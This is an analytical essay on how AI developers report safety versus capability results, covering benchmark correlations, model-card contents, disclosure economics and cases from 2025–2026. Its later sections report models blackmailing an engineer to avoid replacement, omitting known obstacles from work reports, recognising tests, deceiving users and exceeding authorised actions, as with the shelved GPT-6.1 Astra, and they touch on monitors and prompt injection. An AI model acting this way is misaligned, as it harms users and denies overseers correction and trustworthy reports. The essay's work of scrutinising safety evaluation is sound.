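Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability also depends on the score used. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes correlated at only 0.16.

Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, although it was one of the weakest of the 18 models that completed three of the agent tests. It also labelled only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as safe, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's good score may reflect caution, incompetence or both.

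Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found faults that a correlation with capability wouldn't reveal. Of the benchmarks, 81% covered only known risks with triggers chosen in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity levels.

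They also argue that one can't learn much about actual exposure from a refusal rate without knowing how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Its failure rate was about twice as high for the second group, and such requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the failure rate by the frequency gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and 69 for hate, a sixfold difference. These figures only estimate exposure, because they don't include how much damage each answer does.

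### How much depends on the choice of models

In the invented example, truthfulness and capability had a correlation of 0.8 across four models. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would still occur one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four models give one.

Larger groups of models can mislead too. Wang and colleagues first compared R-Judge with AgentHarm on seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, as if models better at recognising harmless actions were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

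The correlation with capability can also depend on the kind of model. Ren and colleagues report generally similar results for base models and chat models, but some differed considerably. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation between capability and resistance was −0.792 among base models and −0.314 among chat models. A likely reason is that base models have had no refusal training, so lack of knowledge is the main thing that stops them from giving harmful answers.

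Trends can also reverse as models grow. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more of the misconceptions in their training data, but even larger models did better. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change. A useful repeat would need many models. Wang and colleagues calculate that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more.

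## What model cards report about capability and about safety

Wang and colleagues compared about 20 models by running safety tests themselves. They would have struggled to compare them using the developers' publications, because developers write a great deal about safety but seldom report results on the same tests.

### The shared benchmarks

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, examined which results developers had published for seven well-known models on nine popular capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. The report uses "responsible AI" for matters such as fairness, security and factual accuracy. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

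| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

With seven models and nine benchmarks in each category, developers reported 36 of 63 possible results for capability and 5 of 63 for responsible AI. xAI reported none of the nine capability benchmarks for Grok 4.1, but three of the models have eight capability results each, so any two of them share at least seven tests. GPT-5.2's only responsible-AI result is on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test that no other developer reported, so readers can't compare GPT-5.2 with any of the other six models on any of the nine responsible-AI tests.

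Stanford HAI points out that the companies run internal tests, red-teaming and alignment tests, but rarely disclose them through a common set of benchmarks. A blank entry therefore doesn't mean that a developer ignored the subject.

The choice of benchmarks also makes the gap look a little worse than it is. Most of the nine date from 2024 or earlier, and some measure ability. Cybench sets security tasks, WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and SimpleQA tests factual recall, so reporting all three would tell readers more about a model's abilities than about its behavior. Developers also use public safety tests that aren't on the list. Besides BBQ, which is on the list, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has sections on MASK and on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, which is the use of hidden instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent.

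Independent evaluators could fill the gap by running every model on the same safety tests, but according to Stanford HAI, the best-known evaluators (Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena) mostly measure reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. This is partly because some safety properties are hard to score the same way for every use. For example, a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a hospital. This reason applies much less to refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, which mean roughly the same thing for every chatbot.

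Missing results are normal in the wider field. The *Evaluation Cards* project counts 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Even if no result is a duplicate, that covers under 3% of the possible pairings of a model with a benchmark. Not every pairing is useful, since a model that only writes code doesn't need a medical advice benchmark. But the leading developers have settled on a common core of capability tests that most of them report, and they have no such core for safety.

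### Bias, privacy and other social effects

The largest count of what developers disclose about social effects comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They scored 186 reports developers published at release and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely from third parties. They checked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label and moderate data.

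Developers reported little on these subjects, often superficially, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, what the training cost and who did the moderation. In interviews, developers said such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped adoption of the product or a regulation required them.

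These findings don't cover catastrophic risk. Reuel and colleagues left reports by the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo out of their count because most of that work concerns other topics, such as biosecurity. If a developer replaced its section on bias with 20 pages on biological weapons, their count would reflect the removal but not the addition.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The main gaps in disclosure concern training data, computing resources and effects after release, so the fall is weak evidence of whether companies tested their models for danger.

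### How the newest cards divide their pages

The cards themselves don't support the simple charge that the leading developers neglect safety. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides the space like this:

| Subject | Pages | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk thresholds | 14–44 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 45–58 | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | 59–76 | 18 |
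| Misuse of agents and prompt injection | 77–89 | 13 |
| Alignment | 90–138 | 49 |
| Welfare of the model | 139–165 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | 40 |

The card has 125 pages on safety and 40 on capability. However, roughly 40 of the safety pages report dangerous-capability evaluations, which cover biology and chemistry, automated research, hacking, and skill at evading monitors. If those pages are counted under capability instead, the card has about 80 pages on capability and about 85 on conduct and safeguards.

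The number of tests per page differs even more than the length. The capability chapter covers more than 30 named tests in 40 pages, and three of its sections on software engineering start on the same page. The automated audit of the model's behaviour alone takes 18 pages, including a part on what the audit might miss. Anthropic can report a well-known benchmark in a paragraph because others have already published the questions and the scoring rule. It has to describe its own behavioural tests from scratch, and outsiders usually still can't run them from the description.

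Pages 20 to 70 of OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra cover alignment and "monitorability", meaning how well a monitor can tell what the model is doing. The headline capability scores are on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings.

Google divides its reporting between two documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to provide "essential information" on the model, including limitations and safety performance. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published its assessment of severe risks in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. That report covers biological, chemical and nuclear information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Someone who reads only a Google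 model card could easily underestimate how much the company tests, and would certainly do so if they judged by the card's page count.

Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, although the company had promised at the Seoul summit the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI published their September 2026 cards on the day they released the models.

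### A capability score and a biology exercise

Comparing one capability result with one safety result, and asking what a reader can do with each, is more informative than counting pages. Page counts show that a company has something to report, but not how useful the results are.

Anthropic's November release provides examples of both capability and safety results. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools. The safety result comes from an exercise in the company's model card, quoted by Mowshowitz. Participants had 16 hours and the help of Mythos 5.2 to work on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days.

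| | Humanity's Last Exam | Biology exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 74.2% | 15 working days of work |
| Comparison | Other models, from 57.2% to 67.7% | Opus 5.5, at 8.4 working days |
| Level that would change a decision | None needed | Not clear |
| Error range | Readers can estimate it | Readers can't estimate it |
| Can an outsider repeat it? | Yes, approximately | Only with new experts, new graders and special access |

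Readers can estimate the exam's margin of error from the number of questions. If Anthropic used all 2,500, the 95% interval is about ±1.7 points, so the lead over the next model is far larger than chance would produce. An outsider with the questions and a paid account can also repeat the test. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic printed the blocklist it used for the exam.

That kind of calculation doesn't work for the 15 days, because the figure is the graders' opinion about work that nobody did. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is also imprecise, because the graders judged different submissions and part of the rise could have come from teams attempting more.

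In the same exercise, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have completed the task in the time available without the model. With so few people, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 54% to 96%. Even with a larger group, Anthropic would only have learned what participants believed about doing the task without the model, which they hadn't tried. A control group without the model would give firmer evidence but would take more experts' time.

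The most important omission is the score that would change Anthropic's conclusion. An exam score doesn't need a pass mark, because readers can compare models and decide for themselves which one to buy. But the biology exercise helps Anthropic decide whether Mythos 5.2 can stand in for scarce experts. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is decent evidence that it can't, but Anthropic doesn't say whether a 5 or an 8 would have changed its mind. Mowshowitz asks for clarity on this point. Anthropic does state levels for some of its automated biology tests, but when Mythos 5.1 passed one of them, the company still had to weigh the result against the other evidence.

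The exercise's graders found that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. Someone deciding whether the model could guide a weapons programme learns more from that description than from a percentage score on the exam. Replacing the exercise with a multiple-choice test would make the result easier to compare but less relevant to that decision.

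### Safety scores that only the developer can compare

Model cards report many safety results as plain percentages, but most of these results compare a developer's new model only with that developer's older models.

In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic compares the model's behaviour in the automated audit with that of three of its own models, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. For capability, it also compares Fable 5.1 with other developers' models. OpenAI compares Astra's safety with that of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and warns that readers generally shouldn't compare the scores with those in its earlier cards, because the policies, graders and data have changed.

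The choice of prompts complicates the comparison. OpenAI built its main set of harmful-request tests, the Production Benchmarks, around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It also designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI discloses this and says that the older models' low scores are therefore expected and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

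This way of choosing prompts can make a new model look safer than an old one when it isn't. Suppose the two models are equally safe, and each gives harmful answers to a different 1% of prompts. If testers keep only the prompts that the old model answered harmfully, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 100%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it always favours the new model. A fair comparison needs prompts that testers chose without looking at either model's answers, or an equal number chosen to target each model.

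Even so, Astra's improvement is probably real. OpenAI took half of the fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to create training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns. In that test, Astra succeeds with a budget of n attacks only if it resists all n, so the score reflects resistance to a persistent attacker much better than a single refusal rate does.

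The fixed jailbreak tests also come with 95% confidence intervals. In an image test, OpenAI reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on hateful content, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Safety tests can therefore follow standard practices for good measurement.

When a safety score is close to 100%, a small rise can mean a large drop in failures. Astra's resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so its failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models score near the top. Capability benchmarks also become too easy, but anybody can run old and new models on the replacement for a public benchmark, while readers depend on the developer to rerun its older models when a private safety test is replaced. OpenAI does this for only a few of its older models.

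Simplified launch figures can add to the confusion. OpenAI's launch page features one safety result prominently, that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, while Astra never did. The card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum effort in what appears to be the same honeypot test. The difference may simply reflect effort settings. Astra's zero should be interpreted more cautiously, because its reasoning during that test contained a good deal of metagaming. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

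### What critics asked for in 2025

Three criticisms from 2025 concerned the quality of safety reporting rather than the amount. They were about method, safeguards, and the reasoning from results to conclusions.

Reed and colleagues checked the chemical and biological tests in three developers' reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. Under STREAM, a report should give enough detail for an outsider to judge what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the decision. The scoring rule is one such detail. A reader who compared o3's 59% on the easier version of the virology test with the human experts' 22% on the harder version would overestimate the model's lead by 15 points.

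In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading companies' disclosures. They found that few companies tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, that methods were not standardised, and that companies often described results too vaguely to inform policy. Without results from both tests, readers can't tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or refuses to share it, or how well the safeguards restrict a dangerous ability.

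Bowen and colleagues' proposal carries a risk, since a detailed account of what a model can do without safeguards could help attackers identify which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking. They therefore recommended that companies disclose these capability results to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what the public sees.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, made the broadest criticism in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that companies reported strong results on biological and cybersecurity tests, concluded that the model was not dangerous, and usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. His examples included o3, which matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests in OpenAI's report.

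This is a more serious problem than a missing error range. If a model fails a test that a competent attacker would pass, readers can easily follow the inference that it is safe. If it beats the experts and the developer still considers it safe, the developer must be relying on something outside the test, such as the difficulty of laboratory work, and readers can't assess that reasoning unless the developer states it. Developers can list the results behind a judgement and say how much each one counted, even though a threshold such as "significantly helps a novice" doesn't translate neatly into a score and an honest judgement may draw on many weak results.

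### What later cards have changed

Anthropic now states in each section of a model card which safeguard configuration it tested. It generally uses Mythos to show the model's underlying ability and Fable to show what the public gets, and it gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The capability scores at the launch of Fable 5.2 were measured with safeguards on unless Anthropic notes otherwise, so they show how the product customers can buy performs.

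SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra came close to what Bowen and colleagues had wanted. The group tested variants of the model with every safeguard in place, with the external biological filters off, and with both those filters and the model's own biological safeguards removed. SecureBio could therefore separate the model's capability from the effects of its refusals and of the filters, which is how it found that refusals were missing in an early version.

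Developers have also become more open in their cards about results that got worse. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models it compared in tests of agents, run without its extra production safeguards. It also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work, so the two results may reflect a single shift towards compliance. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic distinguished the changes it considered real from a slight fall on election integrity that was within the margin of error.

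OpenAI did much the same in November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company reported its new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, and adjusted their refusals in response. The models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, and Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for stating the jailbreak problem plainly. He is less impressed that most alignment scores stayed level, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so a level score could hide a decline. The increase in test recognition makes this plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

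Model cards also now change after publication. OpenAI made six sets of changes to the Astra card in its first month, and dated and explained each one. It corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. It also updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, which preserves a link between old and new scores. Corrections like these are a good sign, but anyone who quoted the card in its first week may now be repeating a wrong number.

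Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint. It sets out the company's argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one is that the expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Readers can now see which claim a given test supports and which claim would lose support if the test were misleading. However, the report still expresses the strength of each claim in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which careful readers could take to mean quite different probabilities.

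The newest biology assessments also give clearer reasons. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 below its higher biological threshold partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. Anthropic would need a new argument to put a later model without those weaknesses below the threshold.

For AI research, Anthropic has gone further and used a numerical threshold, writing in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz reports that in early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He argues from this that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. METR's estimate doesn't settle the question, because its central value is just under 2 and its range extends well above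 2. But because the threshold is a number, outsiders can say exactly what they disagree with, which they couldn't do for the biology threshold.

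## Why developers publish benchmark gains more readily than safety results

Leading developers report most of the same capability benchmarks but very few of the same safety tests. Immature methods explain part of the difference, and incentives may explain much of the rest. Buyers and investors can compare capability scores, so a higher score helps a company sell its product and recruit staff. A good safety result helps less because it is hard to compare with a rival's, and a bad one exposes the company to blame. Safety tests also take time just before a launch, when delays are most expensive. If all this is true, a company that follows its own interest will publish benchmark gains at once, and safety results late or in part.

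### What a higher score is worth

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released version later ranked 32nd. Meta risked public embarrassment for the higher ranking, so it presumably expected the ranking to be valuable.

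Buyers may rely on benchmark scores less than developers think. In *More than Marketing?* (2025), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who use benchmarks in research, product development and policy. Researchers considered public benchmarks a fair measure of progress, but people in product and policy roles often found them inadequate for real decisions. Still, a score may get a model onto a buyer's shortlist, and it takes the buyer no effort to read.

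Investors press developers for growth. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed, because Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. These figures suggest that a developer can disclose safety information without ruining its sales, since Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI while publishing model cards hundreds of pages long. They don't show how much of either company's revenue came from benchmark scores.

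### What a safety result is worth

The most direct evidence about motives comes from developers themselves. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues held interviews of about half an hour each with staff at commercial and non-profit developers about tests of social effects such as bias and environmental damage. One commercial developer said that companies often run such tests only for adoption, business metrics or regulation, and that it played down bias in the current political climate. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies reported nothing about it to avoid looking bad.

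Fear of blame can also lead to more testing. The developer who described playing down bias said that sensitive content got "very intensive evaluation", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another interviewee said that companies understand how a toxic answer can damage their reputation, but that unequal performance across groups is less obvious to them. A company might therefore test thoroughly for embarrassing faults but not publish the results that make it look bad.

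Interviewees also gave reasons unrelated to image, including a shortage of researchers, a lack of meaningful tests and the time it takes to design new ones. A non-profit developer that didn't own its computers had trouble estimating its environmental impact because some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the questions were about social effects, not biological weapons or deception. The interviews show that concern about image is one motive for not publishing safety results, but not how much of the non-publication it explains.

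Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 shows how publishing a bad result can hurt the company that looked for it. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that Claude had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being replaced, and the press covered this widely as a story about Claude. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The other developers had not published this finding about their own models before Anthropic did.

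### What testing costs

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. According to one person who had tested GPT-4, some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing, so a few days of testing would have missed them.

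Writing up the results also takes time. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, note that model cards are slow to produce, a particular problem when a developer releases many models quickly. They propose a much shorter form listing each ability or risk tested, the benchmark, the scoring method and the result. They doubt that the cost of testing is a good excuse for large developers. Most of the tests they have in mind resemble ones developers already run internally, and a team that can train a model with billions of parameters can probably afford a standard set.

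More computing power can speed up automated tests of refusals or bias, but not expert red-teaming or studies with human participants. Time pressure is therefore a fair reason for developers to publish some safety results after a launch, but a poor reason to omit the results of automated tests.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a theory of voluntary disclosure in which self-interest forces nearly every company to publish information rather than withhold it. Grossman developed the theory in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

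Suppose the quality of sellers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller can prove its quality for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller is silent, buyers expect 50, so sellers above 50 gain by disclosing. Buyers then infer that the silent sellers are below 50 and expect 25 from them, so sellers above 25 disclose as well. This continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose, so buyers are right to treat silence as a sign of low quality.

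Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982). Suppose it costs 15. A seller of quality t receives t − 15 by disclosing. If everyone below t is silent, a silent seller receives t/2, the average quality of that group. The seller at the boundary is indifferent between the two, so

t − 15 = t/2

which gives t = 30. Sellers below 30 stay silent, and buyers pay 15 for their products. The table follows both versions of the process from the point at which every seller is silent.

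| Round | Still silent if disclosure is free | Still silent if disclosure costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 50 | Below 65 |
| 2 | Below 25 | Below 47.5 |
| 3 | Below 12.5 | Below 38.75 |
| 4 | Below 6.25 | Below 34.4 |
| End | Only the worst | Below 30 |

The boundary is always twice the cost of disclosing, so a small cost can keep many sellers quiet. At a cost of 50 or more, no seller gains by disclosing.

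### Why the theory fails for safety results

Capability scores come fairly close to meeting the theory's conditions. Anyone with a paid account can rerun a public benchmark, the test is cheap compared with training the model, and buyers know the developer has almost certainly run it. Buyers also bear the loss themselves if they choose a weak model.

Buyers can't check most safety results in this way. If a careless developer can describe its model as safe in the same words as a careful one, buyers have no reason to believe either. The careful developer then gains little from publishing, even if its results are excellent.

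Disclosing safety results also has costs beyond the test and the write-up. A detailed result can help attackers, and a bad one may attract regulators and the press. If these raise the cost of disclosure in the example from 15 to 25, the boundary rises from 30 to 50 and half of the sellers stay silent.

Silence is also harder to interpret when a developer may not have run the test at all. Dye analysed this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose disclosure is free, but only half of the sellers have tested their products and buyers can't tell which. Sellers that haven't tested are silent and have an average quality of 50. Those that have tested are silent only if their result is below t. The seller at the boundary again receives the same whether it discloses or not:

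t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (t/100) × (t/2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

The right-hand side is the average quality of all silent sellers. The solution is t ≈ 41, so about 41% of the sellers that have tested withhold their results. Publishing would cost them nothing, but they benefit from looking like sellers that never tested.

The theory also assumes that buyers are suspicious enough of missing results. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with a low number often withheld it, and the players who had to guess the number guessed too high. Readers of a model card have a harder task because they must first notice that a result is missing from a document of several hundred pages.

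The most serious market failure is that the harm from an unsafe model can fall mostly on people other than the buyer. A company choosing a coding assistant therefore has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help with biological viruses. In Jovanovic's model, sellers disclose more than is good for society, because disclosure costs money and only changes which seller the buyers pay. That conclusion doesn't apply when a published result could help prevent harm to people outside the sale, and market pressure alone will then produce too little disclosure. One non-profit developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues thought legislation was needed, though another interviewee warned against letting companies shape the rules.

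### Selective capability scores

Developers also choose which capability results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4.

If 27 versions of a model are equally good and their scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the site, and the copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

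Access to the site's data gave some developers a second advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 open models together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could submit several versions. New votes after a model's release also correct a score that was due to luck, but not one that comes from training for the voters' tastes.

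A developer's score can also be accurate but describe something that customers can't use. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and found that the model solved about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems, so both figures could be right. Stanford HAI's 2026 index notes that independent tests don't always confirm developers' scores. Dhar and colleagues add that developers often leave out the scoring method or prompt style.

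Developers publish flattering results on both capability and safety, so the incentive argument shouldn't depend on capability reporting being candid. Outsiders soon exposed the gap between the model Meta advertised and the one it released, because anyone could run the released model. It is much harder for them to expose a flattering safety result from a private test.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

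The timing of benchmark and safety results can be compared directly for three releases in 2025. In all three cases, developers published the benchmark scores on launch day.

| Model | Launch | A score at launch | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam | Short model card on 16 April |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified | No card; some results on a web page on 14 May |
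| Grok 4 | 9 July | 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Model card on 20 August |

Google told TechCrunch that it considered the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. This was a weak excuse, since the public could already use the model. The card that followed in April was about six pages, and critics complained that it contained little about severe risks. Google later published more, including results under its Frontier Safety Framework.

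OpenAI said it would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. This is a better argument, since OpenAI's o3 was more capable and did get a card. But a weaker model can still behave badly, and GPT-4.1 later resorted to blackmail in four out of five runs of Anthropic's scenario. In May, OpenAI published a web page with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1.

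xAI launched Grok 4 with no safety report, and researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. The card that xAI published six weeks later included an unflattering result, a lying rate of 43% on the MASK honesty test. The delay fits the theory that companies hold back bad news, but it could also have come from haste or a shortage of staff.

All three developers eventually published something, and the criticism seems to have had an effect. Google and xAI both released cards with their next major models in November 2025. Silence counts as bad news when enough people notice it, but people are much more likely to notice a missing card than one missing test in a long card.

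### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is the best evidence against the incentive argument. In July, a safety test of its models had turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after other work resumed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the attack and early signs that the coming Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

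As an extra precaution, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. According to Liu Xiaojie, the company estimated that this used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also began to revise its safety framework.

In late September, OpenAI went further and shelved a finished product. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the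 bar", showed high levels of deception, and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI held back a more capable model because of alignment tests, and it described the failures publicly. A company that cared only about scores would have released the model. The same trait seems to have produced both the gain in capability and the problem. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

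The case is weaker evidence about risks to outsiders. An agent that deceives its user and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. It would have no such reason if the model's only problem were that it gave terrorists useful advice. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the publicity was not entirely voluntary. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to look responsible.

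Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claim that it paused for safety reasons. Liu Xiaojie reports that after the August pause, some people online suggested that safety could become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Nothing in the published accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this suspicion, and Jain's reasons were specific. Still, a laboratory could give the same explanation whether its model was dangerous or disappointing, so such announcements are more convincing when they come with test results.

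The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version. The next day, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Slower releases put a company at a disadvantage when its rivals keep going. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories. A joint pause would reduce the danger more than a pause at one company, but it would also keep OpenAI from falling behind.

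### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, but he judged current models to be low-risk. Both therefore consider the danger serious, and Hubinger's assessment of current models doesn't address Coxon's charge that the companies are acting irresponsibly.

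David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The shelved model supports OpenAI's claim that it slowed down when necessary. But a company can stop one dangerous release and still have a poor culture, and Robinson was better placed than most to know how OpenAI produced its safety reports.

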